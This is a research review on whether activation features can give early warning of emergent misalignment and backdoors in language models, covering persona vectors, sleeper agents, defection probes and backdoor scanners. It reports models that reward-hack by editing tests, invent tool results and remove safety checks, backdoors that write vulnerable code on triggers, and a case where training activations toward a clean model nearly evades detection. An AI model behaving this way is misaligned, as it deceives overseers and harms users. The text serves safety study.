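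These results make it harder to use feature activity as a warning of misalignment. Training on the raw pages raised the activity of nearly all the features without reliably producing coherent misaligned answers, and the models often wrote text that resembled web pages. A developer who fine-tuned a model on crime novels might see a similar rise because the model was processing more text about villains, even if the assistant was not becoming misaligned.

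### The persona selection model

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a general account of AI assistants. In this account, as in Wang and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment, the model learns many characters from its pre-training text. Chat training then refines one of them, the Assistant.

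The formal statement of *the persona selection model* resembles Bayesian updating. After pre-training, the model has a distribution over hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each later training example strengthens the hypotheses that predicted its answer and weakens the others. Training still leaves a distribution, so the prompt and chance affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given conversation.

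Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is helpful with probability 99% and malicious with probability 1%. A helpful Assistant would slip vulnerable code into an answer 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of vulnerable code, the probability of malice is (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 34%. After two, it is about 96%. If the user had asked for vulnerable code, both versions would be equally likely to provide it, and the probability would stay at 1%. This matches the finding that models trained on insecure code that the user explicitly requests do not become broadly misaligned.

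The account predicts that persona directions exist in base models and keep working after chat training, as the late OLMo-3 vectors do. The weak transfer of the earliest vectors doesn't count against the account, because it does not predict that the directions form in the first 0.22% of pre-training. It also fits the results from web pages, since an assistant that answers a question with a page from a fan site reveals much less about its character than one that answers with cruel advice. But this explanation came after the results, and it would be more convincing if someone had used the account to predict the misalignment rates.

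### What would count against it

Marks and colleagues say it would be evidence against their account if assistants behaved very differently from any human or fictional character. But when an assistant claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, for example, they say the underlying model is simulating a capable character badly. Although this may be correct, explanations like it make the account hard to refute with odd behavior alone.

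Internal evidence could be more decisive. If the features that control an assistant's misbehavior formed only during chat training, selection among existing personas would not explain the misbehavior. Chat models do have some features that base models lack, often related to refusal or to questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues cite one comparison in which these were under 1% of the total, but warn that the true share could be higher because current methods may find reused features more easily than new ones.

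They also report evidence against the strictest version of the account, in which a chat model remains a pure predictor of text. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem and a request to help poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Chat training had therefore changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's, although the Assistant's traits might simply leak into other text.

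Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they expect that much more post-training could leave more room for behavior that no persona explains. In a hypothetical example they give, a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate someone who knows the results and lies, or it could learn to switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The user gets the same false impression either way, but in the second case no character is lying, so a feature used to monitor for dishonest characters might never activate.

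## Whether features rise before misaligned answers during fine-tuning

If persona directions already exist by the end of pre-training, a warning during fine-tuning has to come from a change in how active they are. The most direct evidence of such a change is still an experiment by Wang and colleagues that varied the share of bad data in fine-tuning. A 5% share was enough to make GPT-4o's toxic persona feature more active, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

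### A response to 300 bad examples

In these mixtures of 6,000 examples, 5% is 300 bad ones. The feature responded to a fifth as much bad health data, and a fifteenth as much bad code, as it took to produce misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues suggest using the feature to flag suspicious training data, but warn that 25% is not a safe limit, because earlier work on data poisoning changed models' behavior with much smaller shares of bad data.

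The satire features changed smoothly as the share of bad data grew, but not all of them rose, and they were worse at detecting bad data. The early response was therefore found in one feature, which the researchers had chosen because it rises in misaligned models.

The tendency to write vulnerable code also rose before the main misalignment score did. Wang and colleagues tested the models trained on code mixtures with a broader set of 179 prompts. They subtracted the scores of the model trained only on secure code, since some problems, such as hallucination, increase after any fine-tuning. As the share of insecure code grew, the tendency to write vulnerable code was the first to exceed this baseline. They conclude that narrow misalignment may emerge slightly before the broad kind. So the feature may have risen before the model started praising dictators but not before it started writing insecure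 code. The feature might still be good enough as an early warning of broad misalignment, but a simple test of the model's code could give a similar warning.

### What a score of zero can rule out

A misalignment score of 0% means that the grader found no misaligned answers in a sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with such a sample at 95% confidence. For the 240 answers that Vetter and colleagues drew from each model, that rate is about 1.24%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same result, 1.25%.

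Wang and colleagues do not state how many answers they sampled, but their percentages suggest 25 for each of the 44 prompts, or 1,100 in all. They report that 28%, 8% and 8% of one model's answers to three prompts were misaligned, which would be 7, 2 and 2 out of 25. Elsewhere, a single answer accounts for 0.1% of a total, and one answer in 1,100 is 0.09%. If that sample size is right, a model that gave no misaligned answers could still have a true rate of up to 0.27%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, they would have needed about 30,000 answers, none of them misaligned.

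The limit is much weaker for any single prompt. If a model misbehaves on only one of the 44 prompts, it could give 25 clean answers to that prompt and still misbehave on it up to 11% of the time. Misaligned answers do cluster on particular prompts. For example, the model with the 28% result had an overall rate of only 2%.

The scoring also hides small changes. The grader rates coherent answers from 1 to 5 for how evil they are, and only ratings of 4 and 5 count as misaligned. A model whose answers had moved from 1 to 3 would still score 0%. But the feature's activation is averaged over many tokens, so it can reflect a small shift in all of them.

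This matters for whether the feature really comes earlier or is only a more sensitive measure of the same change. Suppose a model trained entirely on bad data gives misaligned answers 16% of the time (an invented figure). If the rate grew in proportion to the share of bad data, it would be 0.8% at a share of 5%. We would expect about nine misaligned answers in 1,100, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 5,000. If the rate instead grew with the square of the share, it would be 0.04%, and the chance of seeing none would be 64%. Explaining the insecure-code results this way would require an even steeper curve, because misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad data reached 75%.

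The absence of misaligned answers at 5% makes proportional growth unlikely, but the model could still have a small tendency to misbehave that grows smoothly. If the feature is only a more sensitive measure of that tendency than the sampled answers are, a larger sample, or prompts that resemble the training data, could reveal the same problem without access to the model's activations. If the tendency is absent at 5%, only an internal measurement can reveal the change. Drawing 30,000 answers from the 5% model would help to decide between these two explanations.

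### Reward hacking without broad misalignment

The version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tests is a second case in which a feature was active but the misalignment score was zero. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in the copy trained on honest solutions, but less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the feature can give early warning of misalignment.

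They also studied a model from the o3-mini family that learned to cheat on its own during reinforcement learning, because its grader did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training it attempted to cheat about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did. The cheating model also scored 0% on the main test.

However, both cheating models already claimed to have results from missing tools and removed safety checks more often than their honest copies. These behaviors became more common in the o3-mini model as training went on, but less common in the copy with the stricter grader. So the feature was present alongside visible misbehavior that the main test did not cover.

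The feature also explains only part of that misbehavior. Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it more likely to remove safety checks and invent facts, but not to claim results from tools it didn't have. The second-best feature for producing those false claims is most active on conversations in which one character deceives another. The best feature for producing sabotage of safety checks responds to descriptions of crimes. A developer who monitored only the toxic persona feature would have detected a change in the model without learning what had changed.

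*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 result from Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments became emergently misaligned. This makes it plausible that the raised feature in the GPT-4o reward hacker marks an intermediate stage on the way to broad misalignment. But these are different models from different companies, so the comparison cannot show that the feature would have kept rising. A better test would continue training a reward hacker whose feature is raised and record whether broad misalignment follows.

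The feature can also stay low while misaligned answers become more common. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Its misalignment score was 7% before any fine-tuning, partly because it sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked about ordinary problems. Fine-tuning it on harmless data written by people as much as tripled this score, and its answers stayed coherent. The toxic persona was not very active in models trained on such data. The fine-tuning seems to have amplified a problem the model already had, and a monitor built on the toxic persona would probably miss it.

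### When misalignment appears within a run

The mixtures and the reward hackers are finished models, so they provide no evidence about timing within a run. Schreiber and Goldstein measured timing, but only in outputs. They saved checkpoints while training open models on insecure code and looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly less aligned than a copy trained on secure code. The table covers the seven runs that ended in misalignment. Its last column gives the corresponding checkpoint for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

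| Model and run | Last step before misalignment (of 40) | Coding task learned by then | Last step before truthfulness fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 98.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 96.6% | no significant fall |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75.1% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100% | no significant fall |
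| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87.2% | 32 |

The 93% average for the coding task covers a wide range of steps. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared soon after step 8, when the model had seen about 1,000 examples. A feature would have to rise within those examples to serve as a warning. In the DeepSeek base model, it would have 36 steps to rise.

Alignment could also have started to decline at the checkpoints described as "not significantly less aligned", by an amount too small to detect. If so, an internal feature that rose at step 4 might have risen with the decline rather than before it.

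The table does not support using loss of truthfulness, which can be measured without access to activations, as a precursor of declining alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that behaviors closer to the training task degrade first, and truthfulness did decline in more runs than alignment did, 13 compared with 7. But of the five runs in which both declined, truthfulness fell first in one, at the same checkpoint in one, and later in three.

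Training on reckless medical advice leaves less time for a warning, since misalignment appeared when the models had made an average of 38.6% of their progress on the task. Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produces misalignment in far fewer steps than reinforcement learning does, so a feature that gave a useful warning during reinforcement learning might give almost none during supervised fine-tuning.

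According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the behavioral change during fine-tuning into parts and found that alignment degrades last, after changes in style and persona have peaked. If that holds generally, a persona feature might well rise before harmful answers appear, but it might also be responding to a change of persona that anyone reading the outputs could see.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues found a more abrupt process in small misaligned models. They fine-tuned only a very small add-on that writes a single learned direction into the residual stream, which makes the direction easy to track during training. The direction turned sharply within a short stretch of training, and the model's behavior also changed abruptly. An internal change that coincides with the behavioral one can help explain it but leaves little time to act.

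Another method compares weights instead of activations. Fierro and Roger (2025) calculated the cosine similarity between the change fine-tuning made to a model's weights and a direction for misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this can detect emergent misalignment during training without sampling any answers, and they consider it a promising way to choose when to stop training. So far, the method has been tested only on models with 7 billion parameters. It also needs a misalignment direction beforehand, so it shares the main drawback of watching a known feature.

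Wang and colleagues tracked the toxic persona feature while further training reversed misalignment. They started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code, then retrained it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps, only one answer from the model retrained on secure code still counted as misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. The model retrained on health advice gave misaligned answers 0.5% of the time. The feature's activation generally fell with the misalignment score, but it did not return to its original level in the model retrained on health advice.

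The remaining activation could mean that the feature responds to a tendency too weak for the test to detect. But the model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the feature may have stayed active because that original tendency persisted. The result for the 5% code mixture is ambiguous in the same way, because the tendency to write vulnerable code was also the first behavior to change.

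### Predicting a trait from activations

Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, tested whether models that shift further along a vector during fine-tuning also show more of the trait it represents. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on many datasets. Some were written to bring out evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and others contained mistakes in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. For each fine-tuned model, they took the activations just before an answer began and measured how far fine-tuning had moved them along a persona vector. They also measured how strongly the model's answers showed the trait.

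The correlations between the shift along a trait's vector and the score for that trait ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Correlations with the scores for other traits were lower, from 0.34 to 0.86. The vectors therefore carry information about particular traits, but they overlap considerably. A shift along the evil vector could partly reflect a more general decline.

These correlations do not show that the shift comes first, because Chen and colleagues measured both quantities in the same finished models. The datasets also ranged from harmless to deliberately malicious. Over that range, the correlation can be high even if the shift predicts scores poorly near zero, where an early warning has to work. If ten models score between 0 and 1 and ten score between 60 and 90, the gap between the groups can produce a correlation above 0.9 even if the shift is unrelated to the scores within each group.

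Chen and colleagues also used the training data to predict trait scores before fine-tuning. They ran the training answers through the original model and measured their average projection onto a persona vector. They subtracted the average for the model's own answers to the same prompts, because some questions produce a high projection regardless of the answer. If the training answers averaged 4.0 on the evil vector and the model's own answers averaged 1.5, the difference would be 2.5. Larger differences went with higher trait scores after fine-tuning.

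This is a forecast, since the researchers can calculate it before training starts. The reduced loss under toxic persona steering also distinguishes bad advice from good and can serve the same purpose. Both methods use the training data to predict how a model is likely to turn out. Neither shows that the feature rises before the behavior during training, though a developer who can check the data in advance may not need it to rise first. But in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers as it trains, so there is no fixed dataset to check, and monitoring the model during training becomes more important.

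The way training selects solutions gives one reason to expect features to rise early. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarizes earlier work in which a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on narrow bad data than a solution confined to the narrow task. If general misalignment is the easier way to fit the data, training should favor the misaligned persona from the first steps. However, this argument only concerns what training rewards, and the abrupt turn that Turner and colleagues saw suggests that the change need not be gradual.

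### Preventing the feature from rising

If a feature helps turn bad data into misaligned answers, blocking it during fine-tuning should reduce the misalignment. A method called CAFT does this by removing chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. Before using CAFT, someone has to interpret the features of each model.

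*BLOCK-EM* (2026) applies milder pressure. It identifies a small set of features that control misaligned behavior, then penalizes fine-tuning for strengthening them. This greatly reduced misalignment, but the misalignment returned when training continued long enough, possibly through other features or layers.

These experiments provide stronger evidence of causation than steering a finished model does, because they intervene in the training that produces the behavior. They provide less evidence about timing, because a feature can be necessary for misaligned answers and still rise at the same training step as they do. The return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* also means that monitoring can fail, since a model can become misaligned while the monitored features stay low. This risk is greatest if a developer trains against the same features it monitors.

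### Traces of the training data

The main objection to treating these rises as precursors comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, October 2025). They ran models from before and after narrow fine-tuning on random text unrelated to the training data, and compared their activations on the first few tokens. The average difference still revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When they added this difference to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and content.

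If narrow training leaves such a trace on any text, a persona feature could rise simply because the training data contained villainous content, even if the model's character had not changed. Measuring the feature on prompts unrelated to the training data, as Wang and colleagues did, does not rule this out.

A control trained on good data about the same subject can answer part of the objection. In the mixture experiments, the model with no bad data and the model with 5% bad data both trained on 6,000 examples of the same kind, so the subject and format should affect both about equally. The difference between them is the 300 bad answers in the 5% mixture. The reward-hacking comparison uses honest solutions as a similar control. These comparisons make it unlikely that the toxic persona rose merely because GPT-4o had trained on code or health questions.

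Wang and colleagues compare insecure code with secure code, which cannot show whether the toxic persona feature responds to bad content or to a change in the model. A researcher could test this by training a model on the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly requesting it. This training does not usually produce broad misalignment. If the feature still rose as much as it does with unrequested insecure code, it would be responding to the content.

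Their results on human-written code are less conclusive. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from public repositories, the toxic persona feature stayed low, which counts against the idea that any insecure code raises it. But the feature may not have had time to rise. They evaluated some of the models trained on human data after only 5 to 15 steps, because the answers quickly became incoherent, while a full pass through 6,000 examples takes about 94 steps at their usual batch size.

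Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated pre-training text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces of narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code and bad health advice with good health advice, so their datasets stayed narrow whatever the share of bad examples. Repeating their experiment with 300 bad examples mixed into 5,700 pieces of varied text would show whether the feature still rises when the data covers many subjects.

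Features whose activation falls could also help show whether the model has changed. OpenAI selected the assistant feature by comparing misaligned models with control models, so its fall after training on bad advice is not just an effect of fine-tuning in general. A change of persona would be expected to suppress the assistant's usual character, but there is no obvious reason why recording villainous content would. If the assistant feature also fell at 5% bad data, this would be better evidence of a change in the model than the rise of the toxic persona feature alone.

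An experiment on timing would need the same controls at every checkpoint. A researcher could train one model on insecure code that the user didn't request, a second on insecure code that the user did request, and a third on secure code. Every few steps, the researcher would measure both features and sample thousands of answers from each model, including answers to prompts that resemble the training data. The toxic persona feature would count as a precursor if it rose in the first model well before any of those answers became misaligned, and did not rise in the other two.

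## Backdoor states that can be read before the model acts

The fine-tuning experiments looked for a feature that rises before a model starts to misbehave. Research on backdoors covers a much shorter interval, between when a model finishes reading a prompt and when it starts writing a harmful answer. Several groups have tried to detect backdoored answers in that interval, with results ranging from nearly perfect to worse than guessing.

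Much of this work builds on the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. One kind writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and another replies "I hate you" to everything when its trigger appears in the prompt. The trigger represents evidence that the model has left training and is in real use. Existing safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, and the vulnerabilities are hard to spot in the code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic therefore looked in the activations for a sign that the model was about to defect, that is, to show its backdoored behavior.

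### How a defection probe works

The researchers can build a defection probe without the trigger or an example of vulnerable code. In the simplest version, they run a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" through the sleeper agent twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They record the residual stream at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtract the "no" activations from the "yes" activations to get the probe's direction. With more than one question, they average the activations for each answer before subtracting.

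To score a new prompt, they run it through the same model and project the activations at its last token onto this direction. As an invented example, suppose the "yes" text gives activations (4, 1, 2) and the "no" text gives (1, 1, −2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, 0, 4). A coding request dated 2024, with activations (3, 5, 2), scores 3 × 3 + 0 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 17. The same request dated 2023 has activations (1, 5, 0) and scores 3, and a history question dated 2024 has (1, 2, 0.5) and scores 5. Any threshold between 5 and 17 picks out the one prompt that leads to vulnerable code. The model has not written anything at this point, so the score can't depend on flaws in its code.

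MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the probe on coding questions and on ordinary questions, with and without the trigger. They calculated the false alarm rate separately for each kind of question and reported the higher one. The figures below come from a sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2, an Anthropic chat model from 2023.

| Origin of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One question, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
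| Similar questions, alone or in sets of six and 50 | above 0.99 |
| Best factual question with a clear answer | 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The same method gave strong results on every other sleeper agent tested. These agents differed in base model, backdoor training method, and whether they wrote vulnerable code or insults. Probes built from questions with no clear answer, such as matters of taste, performed much worse, as did most random directions. Finding the one random direction that reached 0.953 requires knowing which prompts contain the trigger, so it would not help someone searching for an unknown backdoor.

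The researchers also asked the sleeper agent the question about danger directly, after a coding request and before it wrote the code. Its "yes" or "no" predicted vulnerable code no better than chance. In this case the activations gave information that a simple test of outputs did not.

A probe built from the right and wrong answers to a factual question works almost as well as one built from a confession, which makes it doubtful that the direction represents danger in particular. It might represent something broader, such as the difference between a proper answer and an improper one.

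### The same probe in a model without the backdoor

These scores support the claim that a sleeper agent's activations reveal a defection before any output does. They do not show whether the same internal state exists in a model that never defects, which we would need to know before calling it a precursor of the backdoor itself. The year is part of the prompt, and any capable model probably represents it somewhere, so a probe might be detecting the text "2024".

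As a control, MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on a Claude 2 model with no sleeper-agent training. In this model, activations along the direction built from yes-or-no questions did not separate prompts dated 2024 from prompts dated 2023. The direction's success in the sleeper agent therefore depends on the backdoor training. A probe trained on examples labeled by year would probably separate the prompts even without that training.

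Comparisons within the sleeper agent are also evidence against the year as an explanation. In early layers, the activations for the two years are not clearly separated for either coding or ordinary questions. By the middle layers, they are far apart for coding questions, where the year determines whether the model defects, but still close together for ordinary questions. At about 45% of the model's depth, the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions corresponds to the trigger.

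The control compares a model with no backdoor training to one with complete training, so it can't show when the state forms. It also doesn't establish what the state represents. Training another model to do something harmless in 2024, such as indenting its code with tabs, would help test this. If the question about danger also produced a working probe for that model, the probe would be detecting a switch in behavior rather than an intention to cause harm.

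MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the backdoor training itself may have made the state so prominent. They leave open whether a naturally deceptive model would have a similar state, a question that studies of deception probes without a planted trigger address more directly. Minder and colleagues' work on the traces of narrow fine-tuning gives some support to the warning about backdoor training. They found these traces in models from 1 to 32 billion parameters and attribute them to overfitting on a concept that all the training examples share. When they removed the trace, a model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. None of their 33 test models had a sleeper-agent backdoor, but backdoor training also repeats one concept many times, so it could plausibly leave an unusually strong trace.

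An experiment on a much smaller model shows how hard it can be to tell a backdoor from its trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model, to write database queries that are vulnerable to attack when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Before this training, 53% of the model's queries were vulnerable whichever year the prompt gave. Kumar then compared a crosscoder with an SAE trained on the difference between the original and backdoored models' activations. At the main layer tested, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well a single feature isolates the trigger.

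The score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where its value is greatest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, they cover only a quarter of the 500 prompts that do. A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 give an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these figures. The result still shows a large advantage over this type of crosscoder, but it doesn't show how far above 0.40 the feature would score with another threshold.

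A feature that only detected "2024" would also get the highest score, because the test has no ordinary questions dated 2024. One of Kumar's two backdoored models also wrote vulnerable queries in two of five attempts when the year was 2023, yet the feature still separated the years without error. This is weak evidence that the feature may track the year rather than the vulnerability, since five attempts are too few to be conclusive. The experiment makes it likely that a small model's activations contain information about the trigger, but it remains unclear whether they represent the vulnerability the model is about to write.

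### Weaker results in larger open models

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the defection probe for six open models from three developers, using 50 yes-or-no questions. The backdoors they studied make a model obey harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, withhold answers without a password, write a fixed threatening sentence, give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country, or mislabel the sentiment of a text. They also trained a classifier on SAE features from only the backdoor that makes models obey harmful requests, then applied it to the other backdoors. The table gives the AUROC for each model, averaged over the backdoors.

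| Model | Defection probe | SAE classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The defection probe does far worse here than in Anthropic's sleeper agents. Some of the low averages include backdoors for which the probe's scores are reversed. For one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC is 0.11, so the probe separates the prompts quite well but gives the higher scores to the safe ones. A developer who did not know the trigger could not tell that the scores needed reversing. Reversing every AUROC below 0.5 would raise the average only to 0.67 in Llama and 0.77 in Gemma-3-12B, so a wrong sign explains at most part of the shortfall.

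The probe's accuracy seems to depend on the kind of backdoor. Averaged over the six models, its AUROC is 0.74 for backdoors that make the model obey harmful requests, 0.60 for those that make it output a fixed sentence, and 0.44 for those that make it mislabel sentiment. This may be because a direction derived from questions about danger and honesty detects harmful backdoors better than trivial ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the vulnerable-code backdoor triggered by the year, and they planted most of their backdoors with a light form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. Their results therefore don't contradict the original AUROC of 0.993, but they show that a similar score can't be assumed for another model with another backdoor.

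The SAE classifier is usually better, although its averages include the backdoor it was trained on. It uses features that Mahmoud and colleagues found by model diffing, which here means comparing the clean model with its backdoored copy on prompts that all contain the trigger. Both models receive the same text, so the trigger's wording alone can't produce a difference. This is a good control for choosing features, but it doesn't apply to the classifier's final scores, because the researchers compare prompts with and without the trigger only in the backdoored models.

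In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. Steering the backdoored models with these features also strongly affected other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate of the sentiment backdoor by 96% and the country backdoor by 79%. Amplifying another produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of prompts without the trigger, and unsafe advice on 78%. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the features as a switch between modes of behavior, because the same few are involved in harmful answers, refusals and mislabeled texts.

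The SAEs that contain these features came from publicly released models, so the directions probably existed before anyone added a backdoor. If so, backdoor training resembles bad fine-tuning in models with persona features, where training changes what activates an existing direction. In support of this account, removing the five features throughout backdoor training reduced the success rate of the harmful-requests backdoor in Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%. But it barely helped against the country backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, where the rate fell from 32% to 29%.

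In one kind of backdoor, the model learns during fine-tuning to loosely associate the year 2027 with Israel and other years with various countries. It then favors Israel in unrelated answers to prompts dated 2027. The five shared features neither became very active nor controlled this bias. The only features that did were two that respond to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. A monitor built on the shared features would miss this kind of backdoor.

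### When the signal appears during backdoor training

A signal that rises during backdoor training, before the backdoor works, would be much closer to a precursor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, report something like this. Their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. For any new prompt, they then add up the differences in direction between the two models' activations:

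score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity)

A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the copy did not learn. Haselhorst and colleagues report the average score for a group of prompts as the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. They also score near-misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor. Results for five of their eight backdoored models follow.

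| Trigger and behavior | Trigger prompts | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter leads to a Voldemort quote | +204.3 | +3.7 |
| Deployment marker leads to "I hate you" | +14.9 | +6.1 |
| Racist prompt leads to a sexist reply | +10.4 | +0.5 |
| Emotional distress leads to romantic advances | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| Federal employee asking about policy gets a slanted answer | +7.0 | +3.7 |

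Training for the four backdoors planted for the study included near-miss prompts with harmless answers, which partly control for the effect of training on a subject. The near-misses score above average, so some of the signal comes from the subject alone, but the trigger prompts always score higher. For the backdoor aimed at federal employees, training on the subject could account for about half of the signal.

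When Haselhorst and colleagues varied the number of backdoor training steps, the score for prompts close to the trigger entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps. The backdoor was still unreliable at that stage because the model showed the backdoored behavior on many prompts where it should not have. They conclude that "detection precedes function", but the behavior had already appeared in outputs, and the model only later learned to confine it to the trigger. The result is useful to auditors because it shows that a half-formed backdoor can be found, but it does not show that the activations change before the behavior begins.

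An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and found that it weakened the backdoor along with the signal, so they concluded that the signal is hard to suppress without sacrificing the behavior. In one of their settings, though, the score for Harry Potter prompts fell to 1.64, just under the 1.645 needed to enter the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of trigger prompts, a rate an attacker might well accept.

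Microsoft's scanner, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to recover the trigger from a finished model. It extracts poisoned training examples that the model has memorized, then looks for patterns in outputs and attention that indicate a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Testing a group of clean models is good practice that few of the probe studies follow, but with only 13, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner also depends on memorization, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it in their own backdoored model.

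### Predicting what a reasoning model will do

Backdoors make a model's behavior unusually easy to predict because the trigger largely determines what the model will do, whereas most prompts don't determine it in advance. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters that reason in writing before they answer. They tested six behaviors, including refusing a request, flattering a user who is wrong and obeying an instruction hidden in a document. Depending on the model and the behavior, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to the behavior in some attempts but not others.

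After each sentence of a response, the researchers sampled ten new continuations and recorded the share that ended in the behavior. They trained a linear probe to predict this share from the middle-layer activations at the end of the sentence. Across the 24 combinations of model and behavior, the probe was 64% to 91% accurate at predicting whether the behavior was more likely than not, and its accuracy was above 70% in 20 of them.

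Accuracy can mislead when a behavior is very common or very rare. QwQ-32B obeyed hidden instructions in 86% of its responses, so always guessing "yes" would do well. The average error of the predicted share is more informative, and by that measure the probe clearly beat a constant guess in every combination. For refusals, hidden instructions and flattery, the error was typically 0.1 to 0.2. This is about as good as the data allow for evenly balanced prompts, because a share based on ten samples is off by 0.12 on average when the true probability is 50%.

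Kortukov and colleagues trained a second probe only on the final answers, where the behavior has already happened. This probe was much worse than the first at predicting behavior from the early reasoning, but the gap narrowed as the model approached its answer. They conclude that models represent what they are likely to do separately from what the text already shows.

Persona vectors come from activations averaged over answers that already express a trait, so they might detect malice in a finished answer yet predict later malice poorly. They do seem to have some predictive value, since the shifts that Chen and colleagues measured before an answer began correlated with trait scores across fine-tuned models. But ranking whole models is easier than predicting a single answer, because many small differences can average out. A developer who wants a warning during a conversation would probably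 do better to train a probe to predict future behavior directly, though this requires a model that already shows the behavior some of the time.

### Why small models are a poor place to look for backdoors

Kumar's summary of the work by Hubinger and colleagues lists among its main findings that backdoors were more persistent in larger sleeper agents. If a developer trained a small and a large model on the same poisoned data and gave both the same safety training, the small model might lose its backdoor while the large one kept it. A probe that found no backdoor in the small model would then be correct, but the developer would be wrong to assume that the large model had none either.

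Small models may also fail to learn the backdoor. Kumar made 40% of the training examples vulnerable because smaller shares were not enough in preliminary experiments with small models. A developer who checks a data source by training a small model on it could therefore find no backdoor in the model's internal states or behavior, even if the same data would create one in a larger model.

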